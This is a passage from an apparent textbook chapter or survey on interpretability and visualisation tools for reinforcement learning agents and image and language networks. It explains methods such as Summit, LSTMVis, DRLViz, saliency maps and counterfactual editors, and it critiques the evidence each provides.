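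The two displays did not differ significantly in accuracy, confidence or perceived difficulty. Takagi and colleagues interpret the similar accuracy as a sign that abstraction keeps the important information, but the study was too small to establish this. With nine answers per display for each game, even a difference of nine correct answers to five would not have been significant in the test they used (p ≈ 0.08). The task also tested recognition more than understanding, because participants could find the matching trajectory by comparing scenes without working out the agent's policy.

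The participants' comments are more useful. Most participants found the interface more helpful than animations alone, and they used the slider more than the map. Several liked going through the images at their own pace instead of waiting for an animation to repeat. Participants disagreed about the map, and one said that the omitted frames required a "mental leap" between images. For people new to such displays, a plain row of pictures in order may be a better starting point.

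### What a short summary leaves out

HIGHLIGHTS tends to leave out ordinary behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot stops needlessly 200 times on each trip, and each stop lowers its reward by 0.1. Each decision to stop has an importance of only about 0.1, so none would appear in a summary that includes a decision with importance 9. Yet together the stops lower the reward by 20, more than that one decision could. Viewers also can't tell how common the selected events are. In the Pac-Man study, participants sometimes based their choice on a single clip in which a ghost caught the player. Amir and Amir recommend showing how likely each state is, so that people do not give such events too much or too little weight.

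Errors in the agent's value estimates are a more serious problem. Suppose the estimates for three actions are again 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, but the true values are −4, 5 and 1. The agent takes the first action and loses heavily. The true importance of the state is 9, but the algorithm computes 0.2 and leaves the state out. A summary based on these estimates is therefore least reliable for the mistakes an engineer most needs to find. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poorly trained agents may not identify the states people would consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. That would help only if the agents don't share the error.

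Abstracted trajectories do not depend on value estimates, but they can miss brief events. ST-DBSCAN forms a group only where enough similar states occur close together in time, so a long wait gets a picture, but a collision that lasts three frames may not. Using a medoid to represent each group can also hide rare events. If a group contains 40 segments that show a clean catch and two that show a near miss, the medoid will almost certainly be a clean catch.

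An analyst can reduce these risks by adding some clips chosen at random. A behaviour that takes up 30% of an episode has about a 17% chance of being missing from five random moments (0.7⁵), but one that takes up 1% has a 95% chance. To find rare failures, she can select clips that lead up to a recorded event, such as a lost life or a sudden drop in score. The program should also show how much of the episode each clip or group covers. In the Breakout experiment without random actions, five exciting clips could have left out the 15,000 steps in which the paddle stood still, but a bar showing the share of each action would have made them obvious.

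## Displays of neurons and memory

Summaries of trajectories describe what an agent does, but many of its decisions depend on what its memory contains. To see those contents, an analyst has to look at the activations, and there are too many to draw. A large image classifier can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a recurrent agent produces a new hidden state at every step. Designers therefore rank the neurons by some measure and display the top ones, so the choice of measure largely determines what the analyst can find.

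### One graph for each class

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) summarises how an image classifier represents a whole class of images. The example classifier is InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. *Summit* treats each channel (the map that one filter produces) as a single neuron and uses nine of the network's layers.

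The program first finds the channels that respond most strongly to each class. For every image, it takes the highest activation in each channel's map, because an average over the whole map would dilute a small but distinct feature. It divides each maximum by the sum of the maxima in the layer, then keeps channels from strongest to weakest while their combined share is at most 3%. If the largest shares are 1.4%, 0.9%, 0.6% and 0.5%, it keeps three channels, since the fourth would bring the total to 3.4%. For each class, it then counts the images in which it kept each channel.

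The second step estimates how much the channels in one layer influence those in the next. Before the non-linear function, a channel's map is a sum of contributions from the channels below it:

Yⱼ = Σᵢ Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢ is the map of channel i in the lower layer, Kᵢⱼ is the part of filter j that applies to it, and ∗ is convolution. The program takes the highest value in each contribution, records the five largest contributors to each channel, and again counts them across all the images of the class.

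The channels and their influences form a graph with a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand links. To reduce it, the program scores each channel with Personalized PageRank, a version of the algorithm for ranking web pages. The score depends on the channel's count for the class and its links to other channels. The program shows only the highest-scoring channels in each layer.

The display has one row per layer, with the earliest at the bottom. Each node represents a channel and appears as a synthetic image that strongly activates it. Larger nodes are channels that more images selected, and thicker lines show more frequent influences. Because the synthetic images can be hard to decipher, hovering over one shows the ten dataset patches that activate its channel most.

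A UMAP projection of the classes appears next to the graph, and the analyst can switch it from layer to layer. In the early layers, the horse cart class is near harvesters, threshers and snowploughs. In the middle layers it moves towards bison, wild boar and oxen, and in the last layer it is near the machines again.

### Hands, fish and picture frames

The graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, has no fish or water features in its first layers, but it does have channels for fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish and scales appear only in a middle layer, and they respond to the fish's body rather than its eyes, face or fins. Many of the image patches show fingers holding a fish, and Hohman and colleagues found that most of the original photographs show a person holding the fish. They concluded that the network uses people to recognise a tench. For comparison, they found no people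 in the graph for the lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage people from picking it up.

This is a useful discovery about the data that an analyst might never have thought to look for. The conclusion about the network is less certain, because a photograph of a hand would activate a hand channel whether or not the network used that channel to identify the fish. The links show that such channels contribute to later ones, but the graph ends at the last convolutional layer, before the weights that turn activations into class probabilities. A strong channel in the top row might therefore raise the scores of several kinds of fish equally, or even lower the score for tench. An analyst could test whether the network relies on hands by covering them in the photographs, or by setting the hand channels to zero, and checking whether the probability of "tench" falls.

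Summit's measure of influence also favours channels that increase the activation of others. In the earlier example of a neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3, the contributions are 1 and −3. Ranking by highest value puts the first input above the second, although the second keeps the neuron from activating.

Five channels were strongly active regardless of the image, including one that responded to the picture's frame. Their high activations made them look important for many classes when they were irrelevant, so Hohman and colleagues excluded all five and recomputed every graph.

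### Searching a hidden state for a pattern

In a recurrent network, an analyst also needs to see when each neuron is active. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for this, mainly for networks that predict the next word of a text. It draws each dimension of the hidden state as a line that rises and falls above the words. The designers first tried a heat map, but colour conveys a value less precisely than height, and neighbouring rows look related even though the order of the dimensions is arbitrary.

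Several hundred lines make a tangle, so the analyst selects a phrase that the network might treat as a unit and sets a threshold. The program picks out the dimensions that are "on", meaning at or above the threshold, for every word of the phrase. She can also require them to be off just before or after it. Here is an invented case with a threshold of 0.3 and the phrase "a little prince":

| Dimension | met | a | little | prince | . |
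|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Dimensions 1, 2 and 3 are on throughout the phrase. If the analyst also requires dimensions to be off at "met", only 1 and 3 match.

The program then searches the dataset, often more than a million words, for other passages of any length that activate the same dimensions. It ranks them by the number of dimensions they share with the selection, and breaks ties by putting those with fewer extra dimensions first. For example, a passage that activates dimensions 1 and 3 comes before one that activates 1, 3 and 6, which comes before one that activates only 1. The analyst sees the top 50 and can colour the words by an annotation such as part of speech.

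Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a two-layer network with 650 hidden dimensions that had learned to predict words in newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches were noun phrases, although they began with different words. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases. The training data had no labels for noun or verb phrases.

They state that the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis. To check it, they computed the set of active dimensions for every labelled phrase in part of the dataset and projected the sets with PCA. The projection separated noun phrases from verb phrases, so the matches were not just a lucky choice of examples. But this shows only that the hidden state contains the distinction, and the network might still make little use of it when predicting the next word.

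Single dimensions rarely had a clear meaning in text, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. They were easier to interpret in music. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, some dimensions turned on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved.

LSTMVis reverses Shneiderman's overview-first order by starting from a detail. Its designers had tried overviews, including projections of the hidden states, but found few interpretable patterns in large datasets. The drawback is that the analyst has to suspect a pattern before searching for it.

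### An agent's memory as a heat map

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) again uses a heat map, for an agent that navigates ViZDoom, a simulator based on the video game Doom. The agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, within 525 steps. Each correct item adds 0.5 to its reward, while a wrong one subtracts 0.25 and ends the episode. The layout changes every time, and the agent sees only the 90 degrees in front of it. It therefore has to remember what it has collected, and it would benefit from remembering where it saw the other items.

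Convolutional layers process the image and pass the result to a gated recurrent unit, a simpler alternative to the LSTM. The unit's hidden state consists of 128 numbers between −1 and 1. The output layer computes the probabilities of five movements from these numbers alone, so the agent's memory can affect its actions only through them.

The heat map has a row for each of the 128 dimensions and a column for each step. Positive values are orange, negative values are blue, and values near zero are grey. Because the original order of the rows is arbitrary, the analyst can sort them by one of four measures:

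| Order | Measure for each row |
|---|---|
| Activation | Total size of its values, ignoring the sign |
| Change | Total difference between successive values |
| Stable | The inverse of change |
| Similar | Difference between its average inside a selected interval and outside it |

A row that records whether an item has been collected might switch once from −0.8 to 0.8, a total change of only 1.6. The second measure would rank this row near the bottom and the third near the top. But the third would rank a row that stays at zero even higher, so the analyst still has to look at the colours.

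A cursor links the heat map to the agent's image, its action probabilities and its path on a floor plan. If the analyst marks an area of the plan, the heat map shows only the steps the agent spent there. She can also select a cluster of hidden states in a t-SNE projection. Separate timelines, based on information from the simulator, show when each item was in view. She can drag a timeline onto the heat map and look for rows that change at the same moments.

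Three experts each explored recorded episodes for 35 minutes. One of them had developed the agent and had also worked with the designers on DRLViz. Their observations included these:

| Observation | The expert's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Two rows became active four steps before the agent took the health pack and stayed active until the end | They record that the agent has the health pack |
| One row was active from the first sight of the health pack until the agent had both it and the red armour | It records that the agent has seen the health pack |
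| The agent escaped from a dead end by turning right for about 15 steps, and later entered it again | The memory does not contain the dead end |
| The memory did not visibly react to the blue sphere until the sphere was the next item to collect | The agent concentrates on one item at a time |

The evidence given for some of these interpretations casts doubt on them. A record of having taken the health pack should not appear four steps before the agent takes it, so the two rows may instead have registered that the agent was about to reach it. The agent might also have stored the dead end without using this memory to avoid it. Jaunet and colleagues present the experts' findings as hypotheses that need testing outside DRLViz.

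### Whether the policy uses what the memory contains

A row that changes whenever an item appears is correlated with that item. To find out whether the policy uses the row, an analyst has to change its value and see what the agent does.

Suppose that the corridor robot's hidden state has two dimensions, a and b, and that the robot goes right when a is positive and left when a is negative. In the middle cell, both dimensions are −0.8 on the way to the shelf and 0.8 on the way back with the parcel, so their rows look identical on a heat map. If an analyst changes a to −0.8 on the way back, the robot goes left. Making the same change to b doesn't affect this move, even though b also carries information about the parcel. She should still let the episode continue after changing b, because the network computes the next hidden state from both dimensions, and b may affect a later move.

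Changing one dimension at a time can also miss dimensions that the robot uses. Suppose instead that the robot goes right when a + b is positive. If the analyst sets only a to zero on the way back, the sum is still 0.8, and the robot still goes right. The same happens if she sets only b to zero, so she might conclude that the robot uses neither, although it uses both. The two rows that seemed to record the health pack in DRLViz were very similar, so a test of that interpretation would have to change them together.

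If a dimension is never near zero in normal play, replacing its value with zero may disrupt the network simply because the combination of values is unusual. It is safer to copy the value from a real step where the agent had the same view but had not yet collected the item. The analyst should also change some unrelated dimensions by a similar amount to check whether any disturbance has the same effect.

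Jaunet and colleagues removed part of an agent's memory in an easier task, where the agent only had to collect health packs to survive. They kept the 256 most active of its 512 hidden dimensions and set the others to zero. Over 100 episodes, average survival time fell only from 503.98 to 493.92 steps, and the average number of health packs collected rose slightly, from 37.56 to 37.88. The agent evidently did not need the less active half of its memory for this task. The comparison does not show that it needed all of the more active half, and it cannot confirm what the experts saw in another agent with a smaller memory.

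DRLIVE, which Wang and colleagues built for recurrent agents, sorts the memory cells by several measures to help the analyst find interpretable ones. The analyst can then alter the input to investigate what a cell has captured. If erasing an object from the screen changes a cell's value, that is better evidence than correlation that the cell responds to the object. But the policy might still ignore the cell, and to test that, the analyst would have to change the cell's value as well.

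### A ball in a tilting maze

A robot policy that works in simulation can fail in the real world, where conditions may differ. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a robot arm that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball from the outer ring, through a series of gates, to the centre. The policy receives images from a camera above the maze. It has an LSTM with 256 hidden dimensions and chooses between five actions: tilting either way around two axes, or doing nothing.

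The policy had trained in a simulator with fixed friction. He et al. tested it with 12 starting positions and 10 levels of friction, from zero to twice the training value. The program grouped the 120 paths of the ball by shape and showed the conditions for each group. With higher friction, the ball sometimes got stuck before reaching the centre. With lower friction, it sometimes rolled past its gate, mainly when it started at the top right. The expert who developed the policy had expected friction to matter, but not the starting position.

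They then trained the policy for another 300 steps, always starting the ball at the top right. When they repeated the tests, the ball no longer overshot. Additional training from random positions took about 10,000 more steps to get the same result. This is good evidence that the overview helped, although only for one policy in simulation. The improvement came from comparing paths and test conditions, and didn't require understanding the LSTM.

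To examine the LSTM, He and colleagues convert the hidden state into principal components and calculate how much each component adds to the score of each action:

cⱼ = h′⁽ʲ⁾ M⁻¹ W

The vector h′⁽ʲ⁾ contains the value of component j and zeros for all the others. M⁻¹ converts it back to the original 256 dimensions, and W contains the weights that connect these dimensions to the action scores. For example, a component with a value of 3 that adds 0.1 per unit to the score for a tilt contributes 0.3. Another with a value of 0.5 that adds 2 per unit contributes 1, although it looks paler on a heat map of activations. In one stretch of play, several strongly active components contributed little to the chosen tilt.

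This comes closer than a display of activations to measuring how much the model uses each component. Because the action scores are weighted sums of the hidden dimensions, the calculation is exact for the current step, but it leaves out a component's effect on later steps through the LSTM's memory. A component can also make a large contribution without affecting the choice of action, if it adds the same amount to all five scores.

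He and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the hidden state that led to overshooting. They compared the original and retrained policies under the same conditions and selected the components that differed just before the ball overshot. They searched all the episodes for similar values. The six closest matches all came from the original policy, and in each the ball overshot near the same gate. He and colleagues concluded that the pattern contributed to the error.

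But the pattern might only have reflected that the ball was rolling fast towards that gate, which would produce the same six matches. An analyst could test this by copying the retrained policy's values for these components into the original policy just before the gate and continuing the episode. He and colleagues leave direct changes to the hidden state for future work. They also found two components that were related to the ball's position and the tilt near one gate and contributed to the action there, but they could not extend this finding to the rest of the maze.

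### Why one neuron can respond to several things

One expert in the DRLViz study found a row that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on. At first he thought orange meant that the agent had seen the green armour. But in another episode the row began grey. When he replayed both episodes, he noticed that the first had started with the red armour in view and the second with no armour in view. The row also stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour, even when the red armour was in view. He concluded that the row reflected both whether the agent had seen an armour and whether it had collected the green one.

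Training does not require a dimension to have only one meaning. The next layer computes weighted sums, so it can recover a feature that is spread over many dimensions as well as one that has a dimension to itself. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can share two neurons whose activations may be negative:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
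|---|---|---|
| Green armour | 1 | 0 |
| Red armour | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Health pack | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the products. If only the green armour is present, the result is 1 for the green armour and −0.5 for each of the other two features. Replacing negative results with zero leaves only the green armour. If both armours are present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the result is only about 0.5 for each armour. The arrangement therefore works well if the features rarely occur together, but an analyst who watches neuron 1 will see it respond to all three features.

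A feature dictionary is an attempt to separate such mixtures. A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns to approximate each activation vector h as a sum of directions dₖ with strengths fₖ, none of them negative. Its training minimises

‖h − Σ fₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ fₖ

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises large strengths, so most of them are zero at any one time. A dictionary can contain more directions than there are neurons, so in this example it could recover all three features. PCA could find at most two directions, at right angles to each other.

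By 2025, researchers had built interactive graphs of dictionary features for language models, which link features across layers much as Summit links channels. For an agent like the one in DRLViz, the heat map could have a row for each feature instead of each dimension. The dictionary would have to come from recorded episodes, and a situation that is rare in them might not get its own row. To test a row that seemed to stand for the green armour, an analyst could change its strength, convert the result back to the 128 original dimensions and see whether the agent went after a different item.

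## Attribution and what-if tests of a decision

An analyst can also explain a single action by finding which parts of the observation mattered. Attribution scores, the most common kind of explanation in the review by La Rosa and colleagues, are easy to compute and draw, but they are also easy to misread when applied to agents. The surest way to check a reading is to change something and see what the agent does.

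### Gradients and erasures

The gradient method scores each pixel by the gradient of one output, such as the score of the chosen action, with respect to that pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the pixels, and the resulting heat map is also called a saliency map.

A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose an output is the smaller of x and 1, and x is 3. The gradient is 0 because changing x slightly still gives 1, but setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0. Integrated Gradients, which La Rosa and colleagues list among the widely used methods, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies the average by the distance. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so x scores 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is the whole output. The score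 depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 2, x would score 0, and if the baseline is a black image, a black object always scores 0.

Perturbation methods alter part of the input and measure how much the output changes. The result is closer to what an analyst usually wants to know, but she has to choose what replaces the removed part. A grey square, for example, hides the object underneath but also adds edges and a new colour, which the network may respond to.

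### Blurring an Atari screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, avoid the square by blurring a small region. If I is the latest screen and A is a blurred copy of it, the altered screen is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen position and fades to 0 over several pixels in every direction. Blurring the ball in Pong gives the network less information about where the ball is without adding a new object.

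The score for that position is

S = ½‖π(o) − π(o′)‖²

Here o and o′ are the original and altered observations, and π stands for the policy's outputs before the network normalises them into probabilities. Suppose there are two actions with outputs of 2.0 and 1.0, and the blur changes them to 1.2 and 1.4. The differences are 0.8 and −0.4, their squares add up to 0.80, and S is 0.40. Other changes to the same outputs reveal some limits of the score:

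| Outputs after the blur | S | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.0 (no change) | 0 | 73% |
| 1.2 and 1.4 | 0.40 | 45% |
| 2.8 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0.64 | 73% |

The second and third rows have the same score, although one blur makes the first action less likely and the other makes it more likely. In the last row, both outputs fall by the same amount and the policy does not change, yet this row has the highest score in the table.

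Greydanus and colleagues used the outputs before normalisation because the maps were sharper. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) applies the same formula to the probabilities, which would give the last row a score of 0. This version works poorly when an agent is almost certain. If the outputs go from 10 and 0 to 6 and 0, the probability of the first action drops only from 99.995% to 99.75%, so the map stays nearly blank even though the preference is much weaker. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), which compares four perturbation methods, also describes a score based on how far an action's Q-value falls. Unlike the other two scores, this one keeps its sign.

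The program computes S at every fifth pixel in each direction. An 80 × 80 pixel screen has 256 such positions, so an episode of 2,000 frames needs 512,000 altered screens. The program then enlarges the grid of scores and adds it to the game image in blue. A second map, in red, shows how much each blur changes the value estimate. The frames play in order as a video that shows where the agent is sensitive.

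### What the maps showed

The most convincing result came from an experiment in which the researchers knew the answer beforehand. They added a few pixels to the top of each frame that revealed a strong agent's most probable action, and trained networks to predict that agent's actions. For a control group, the extra pixels had random values. After 3 million frames, all the networks played at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games tested. So the method can detect a cue that a network relies on, at least when the cue has its own fixed place in the frame.

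Other findings depend more on interpretation. A Pong agent won over 95% of its games against the built-in opponent, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From the video alone, Greydanus and colleagues thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. On the maps, the scores were high around the agent's own paddle as it prepared the shot and low almost everywhere else, even on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent is completely predictable.

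They may be right, but the low score on the ball is weak evidence for it. The method blurs only the latest frame, and these agents have an LSTM that retains information from earlier ones. Since the ball moves predictably, the network could infer its position from those earlier frames. In that case, the map shows only that the agent didn't need to see the ball in this one frame. Blurring the ball for twenty frames in a row would be a better test, and playing the agent against a different opponent would be better still.

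In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps for several partly trained agents showed low scores on the ghosts, which the agents kept running into. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it, which anyone can confirm without the maps.

Greydanus and colleagues also tried a version of their method for memory, shrinking the LSTM's cell state by 1% at each step and measuring the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that any disturbance might matter most at that moment, in which case the result would be weak evidence about memory in particular.

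### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, the red map became strong at the left end of the brick wall within 20 frames and remained so for the next 70, while the agent dug its tunnel there. This pattern alone does not show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers draw such conclusions and how well the evidence supports them. It found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of the 90 papers it surveyed. In all 46, researchers interpreted high scores as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some were hard to test even in principle, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

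Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: which objects have high scores, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. If the tunnel claim is true and the agent recognises tunnels in general, the high scores should follow the tunnel when it moves.

They tested this in Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. Toybox changes the game state and then draws the screen normally, whereas a blur changes only the pixels and produces a screen that the game would never draw. For each altered state, the researchers computed gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

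| Claim suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels | Shift the bricks sideways, with or without the ball and paddle | The scores around the tunnel depend on its position |
| The agent in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, uses the displayed points as a guide to its route | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the displayed points | The agent's earnings change, but the maps hardly do |
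| The Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close | Move enemies nearer or farther away | No detectable effect on the enemies' scores |

In Breakout, moving the bricks left weakened the attribution scores around the tunnel, and moving them right strengthened them. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The map therefore does not support the claim that the agent has learned a general skill of aiming at tunnels. The experiment did not test whether the agent would still send the ball into the shifted tunnel, which the analyst could check by letting the altered game continue.

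The Amidar test covered the first 1,000 steps of play, with results averaged over 50 samples. Tampering with the displayed points changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. The scores the maps gave the display stayed close to normal, and their changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27). The maps correctly showed that the agent was sensitive to the display, since tampering with it affected play, but they did not show how the agent used it or which changes would do the most harm.

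The claim about enemies began as an impression from watching the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its score ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, so nearby enemies did not consistently score higher. Measuring the distances would have cast doubt on the claim before any experiment.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools. An analyst can use one to choose which part of the screen to investigate, but needs other evidence to establish what the agent has learned. The team studied only two games and agents without recurrent memory, so their results don't show how often such claims fail in general, but they do show that a plausible interpretation can be wrong with all three kinds of map. The experiment with the extra pixels doesn't contradict this, because it tested whether a map can locate a cue, while the surveyed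 claims are mostly about what a cue means to the agent. In their 2025 survey, Cheng, Yu and Xing complain about low-level explanations, which suggests that the difficulty remains.

### Editing a record until the prediction changes

To go beyond exploration, an analyst needs to edit the input or the model, but only 30 of the 67 systems reviewed by La Rosa and colleagues allow this. In some systems with editable inputs, the user starts from an attribution map, brushes over a high-scoring region to erase it, and sees whether the prediction changes. Another system, VATUN, transforms an image and shows how its attribution map differs from that of the original image. La Rosa and colleagues call for more what-if analysis of both inputs and models.

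*DECE* is a good example of input editing for a model that makes one prediction at a time. Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, designed it for tables of data such as loan applications and medical records. Given a record and a desired prediction, it searches for several counterfactuals at once by minimising

L = L_valid + λ₁ L_dist + λ₂ L_div

The first term penalises a counterfactual that does not lead to the desired prediction. The penalty is zero once the prediction flips, even if the model's output is barely past the decision boundary. The second term adds up the distances from the original record, and the third rewards counterfactuals that differ from one another. Changing a category adds 1 to the distance. Changing a number from x to c adds |c − x| / ((1 + MAD) × range), where MAD is the median distance of the feature's values in the dataset from their median. The same numerical change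 therefore adds less distance in a feature that varies a lot. If blood glucose has a range of 200 and a MAD of 20, and body mass index (BMI) has a range of 50 and a MAD of 5, raising glucose by 42 adds 0.01, the same as raising BMI by 3.

The program then keeps only the few features that changed most and repeats the search with the others fixed. Finally it rounds the values, because some features, such as the number of pregnancies, must be whole numbers, and adjusts them if rounding has undone the flip. The user can lock a feature such as age or restrict its range.

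DECE also tests rules about groups. In one usage scenario, a fictional medical student examines a network that predicts diabetes from the records of 768 women. She suspects that it predicts "healthy" for everyone under 40 with a glucose level under 100. All 167 such women in the data get that prediction. For each feature, DECE searches for counterfactuals in which that feature can take any value while the others stay within the group's limits. If it finds one inside the group with the opposite prediction, the rule is false for the model, even if it holds for every real patient in the data.

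The program finds several counterfactuals. Emma adds limits on BMI and family history, and then excludes women with unusually many pregnancies. The remaining counterfactuals all have a blood pressure of 0. No living patient has that, so the zeros probably stand for missing measurements. After she sets a minimum blood pressure of 40, the group has 86 women and the program finds no more counterfactuals.

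Her final rule describes the network, which is right for only 76% of the test cases, so the rule isn't medical advice. A failed search doesn't prove that the rule has no exceptions, because the optimiser may have missed one. But she has tested the rule on far more cases than the dataset contains. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still discusses DECE among interactive counterfactual tools.

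### Three tests for an agent

An edit in DECE produces a new prediction. Changing an agent's action also changes what it observes later, so an analyst has to decide how far to follow the consequences. She can edit one observation, force one action, or restart from a chosen state and simulate what follows.

| Test | Procedure | What it reveals | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one observation | Change the input at one step and compute the action probabilities again | Whether the policy responds to that part of the input at that step | The network and its hidden state |
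| Force one action | Override the policy once, then let it continue | Whether the agent recovers, and what it does next | An environment that can run on from that step |
| Restart and simulate | Restore a saved state many times and run to the end, with and without a change | How much the change affects the return on average | A simulator that can save and restore its state |

One version of the corridor robot turns back once the shelf is empty, and another follows a fixed five-step routine. To test them, an analyst changes the observation at the shelf from "full shelf" to "empty shelf". The first version should turn back, while the second will grab anyway.

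She can also let the robot pick up the parcel and then force it to grab again at the next step. The first robot sees an empty shelf, goes right twice and delivers the parcel. Its return from that step is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 instead of 8, so the wasted move lowers it by 1.8. The forced grab replaces the second robot's first step to the right. It then takes the last step of its routine and stops in the middle of the corridor with the parcel.

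In this corridor nothing is random, so one run of each is enough. If the wheels sometimes slipped, the analyst would have to restart from the shelf many times and compare averages. (DRLIVE supports edits to the observation, while the test that removed half of an agent's memory in the DRLViz study changed the model instead.)

### Why, why not and when

PolicyExplainer takes a different approach to alternative actions. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why? Why not? When?*, built it for people who know the task but not reinforcement learning. It requires states that consist of understandable features, such as a taxi's position or a patient's immune response. The program lists the states with the agent's action in each and trains a decision tree to predict the action from the features. Every path through the tree is a rule of the form "if these features lie in these ranges, take this action",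 and the program answers three kinds of question with these rules:

| Question | How the user asks | How the program answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Click on the action | It shows the rule for the current state |
| Why not that action? | Drag from the chosen action to the other one | It finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action, and shows both rules |
| When does the agent take this action? | Click on the action's icon | It shows the three rules for that action that cover the most states |

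Each feature appears as a dotted line, and a coloured band runs through the ranges that make up the rule. An answer to "Why not?" has two bands, which run together where the rules share a condition and split where they differ. A pie chart shows how many states the explanation covers. Other panels show the agent's Q-values, its path to the goal and a list of states ranked by how much the choice of action matters, measured as the highest Q-value minus the average.

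In the StackBot example, a robot moves boxes to a goal on a 4 × 4 grid and can carry two at a time. Gary, an invented user, sees it reach a second box and move east without picking it up, though it has room. He asks why it didn't pick up the box. The rules for the two actions differ in remaining capacity. The robot moves on when it already has one box and picks up a box when it has none. Gary then asks when the robot picks up boxes and learns that it never does so when it is already carrying one.

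Gary now knows what the robot tends to do, but not why. The program compared two existing states and never ran the game with the second box picked up. The agent's Q-value is slightly lower for picking it up, but this estimate may be wrong if the agent rarely carried two boxes in training. To find out whether picking it up leads to a worse result, Gary would have to force the pickup and simulate the rest of the task.

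The rules reproduce at least 99% of the agent's choices in the states used to build the tree. Mishra and colleagues deliberately let the tree overfit, which is reasonable when those states include every possible one. But their HIV treatment task has continuous features, and they reduced it to the 568 states they judged most important. High accuracy on those states doesn't guarantee that the rules hold for a patient whose state falls between them. The answer to "Why not?" also depends on the straight-line distance between feature vectors, which the program uses to measure similarity. Unless the features are on similar scales, the one with the largest numbers will largely decide which state is nearest.

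In the first of two studies, ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with written explanations from an earlier method. They answered nine prompts with each interface, three for each question type, and said when they thought they had understood the explanation. Average times ranged from 40 to 59 seconds with PolicyExplainer and from 56 to 98 seconds with the text, but the text times are unreliable because participants sometimes gave up. All ten preferred PolicyExplainer and rated its explanations 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand. In the second study, three HIV researchers used it over several weeks and also found it easier than the text.

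These results show that people liked the diagrams and found them quick to read. The students did not have to predict what the agent would do next, so a student who misunderstood a rule but felt confident would have counted as a success. Participants also said the explanations increased their trust in the agent. More trust is a benefit only if the agent deserves it, and neither study compared trust in a good agent with trust in a faulty one.

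### Rollouts and their noise

Vizarel, the debugging tool by Deshpande and colleagues, does run the agent. The user loads a checkpoint and chooses a number of rollouts, which the system simulates and shows in its linked displays. The designers found that users needed enough rollouts to cover the state space well, because they can't examine situations that never came up. In one example, the temporal-difference errors of an agent controlling a simulated running robot vary widely. The designers suspect that the agent's network overestimates the value of some actions, and suggest trying algorithms known to reduce this problem. An analyst would still have to retrain the agent and check whether the errors shrink.

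*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, 2020) reports that the rollouts for this robot took two minutes and the displays another 45 seconds. In a preliminary survey, users of reinforcement learning gave an average of 7.5 out of 10 when asked whether Vizarel would help them find bugs. This score measures their expectations, and Deshpande proposes a more informative comparison, with prepared debugging scenarios and a control group using existing tools. The published descriptions of Vizarel do not include editing an observation, forcing an action or restarting from a selected step. An analyst would have to write her own code for those tests and could then use the displays to inspect the results.

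If she does, she will need many runs. Suppose that the return varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10, and that she simulates 200 continuations with the agent's own action and 200 with a forced one. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(10²/200 + 10²/200) = 1.0

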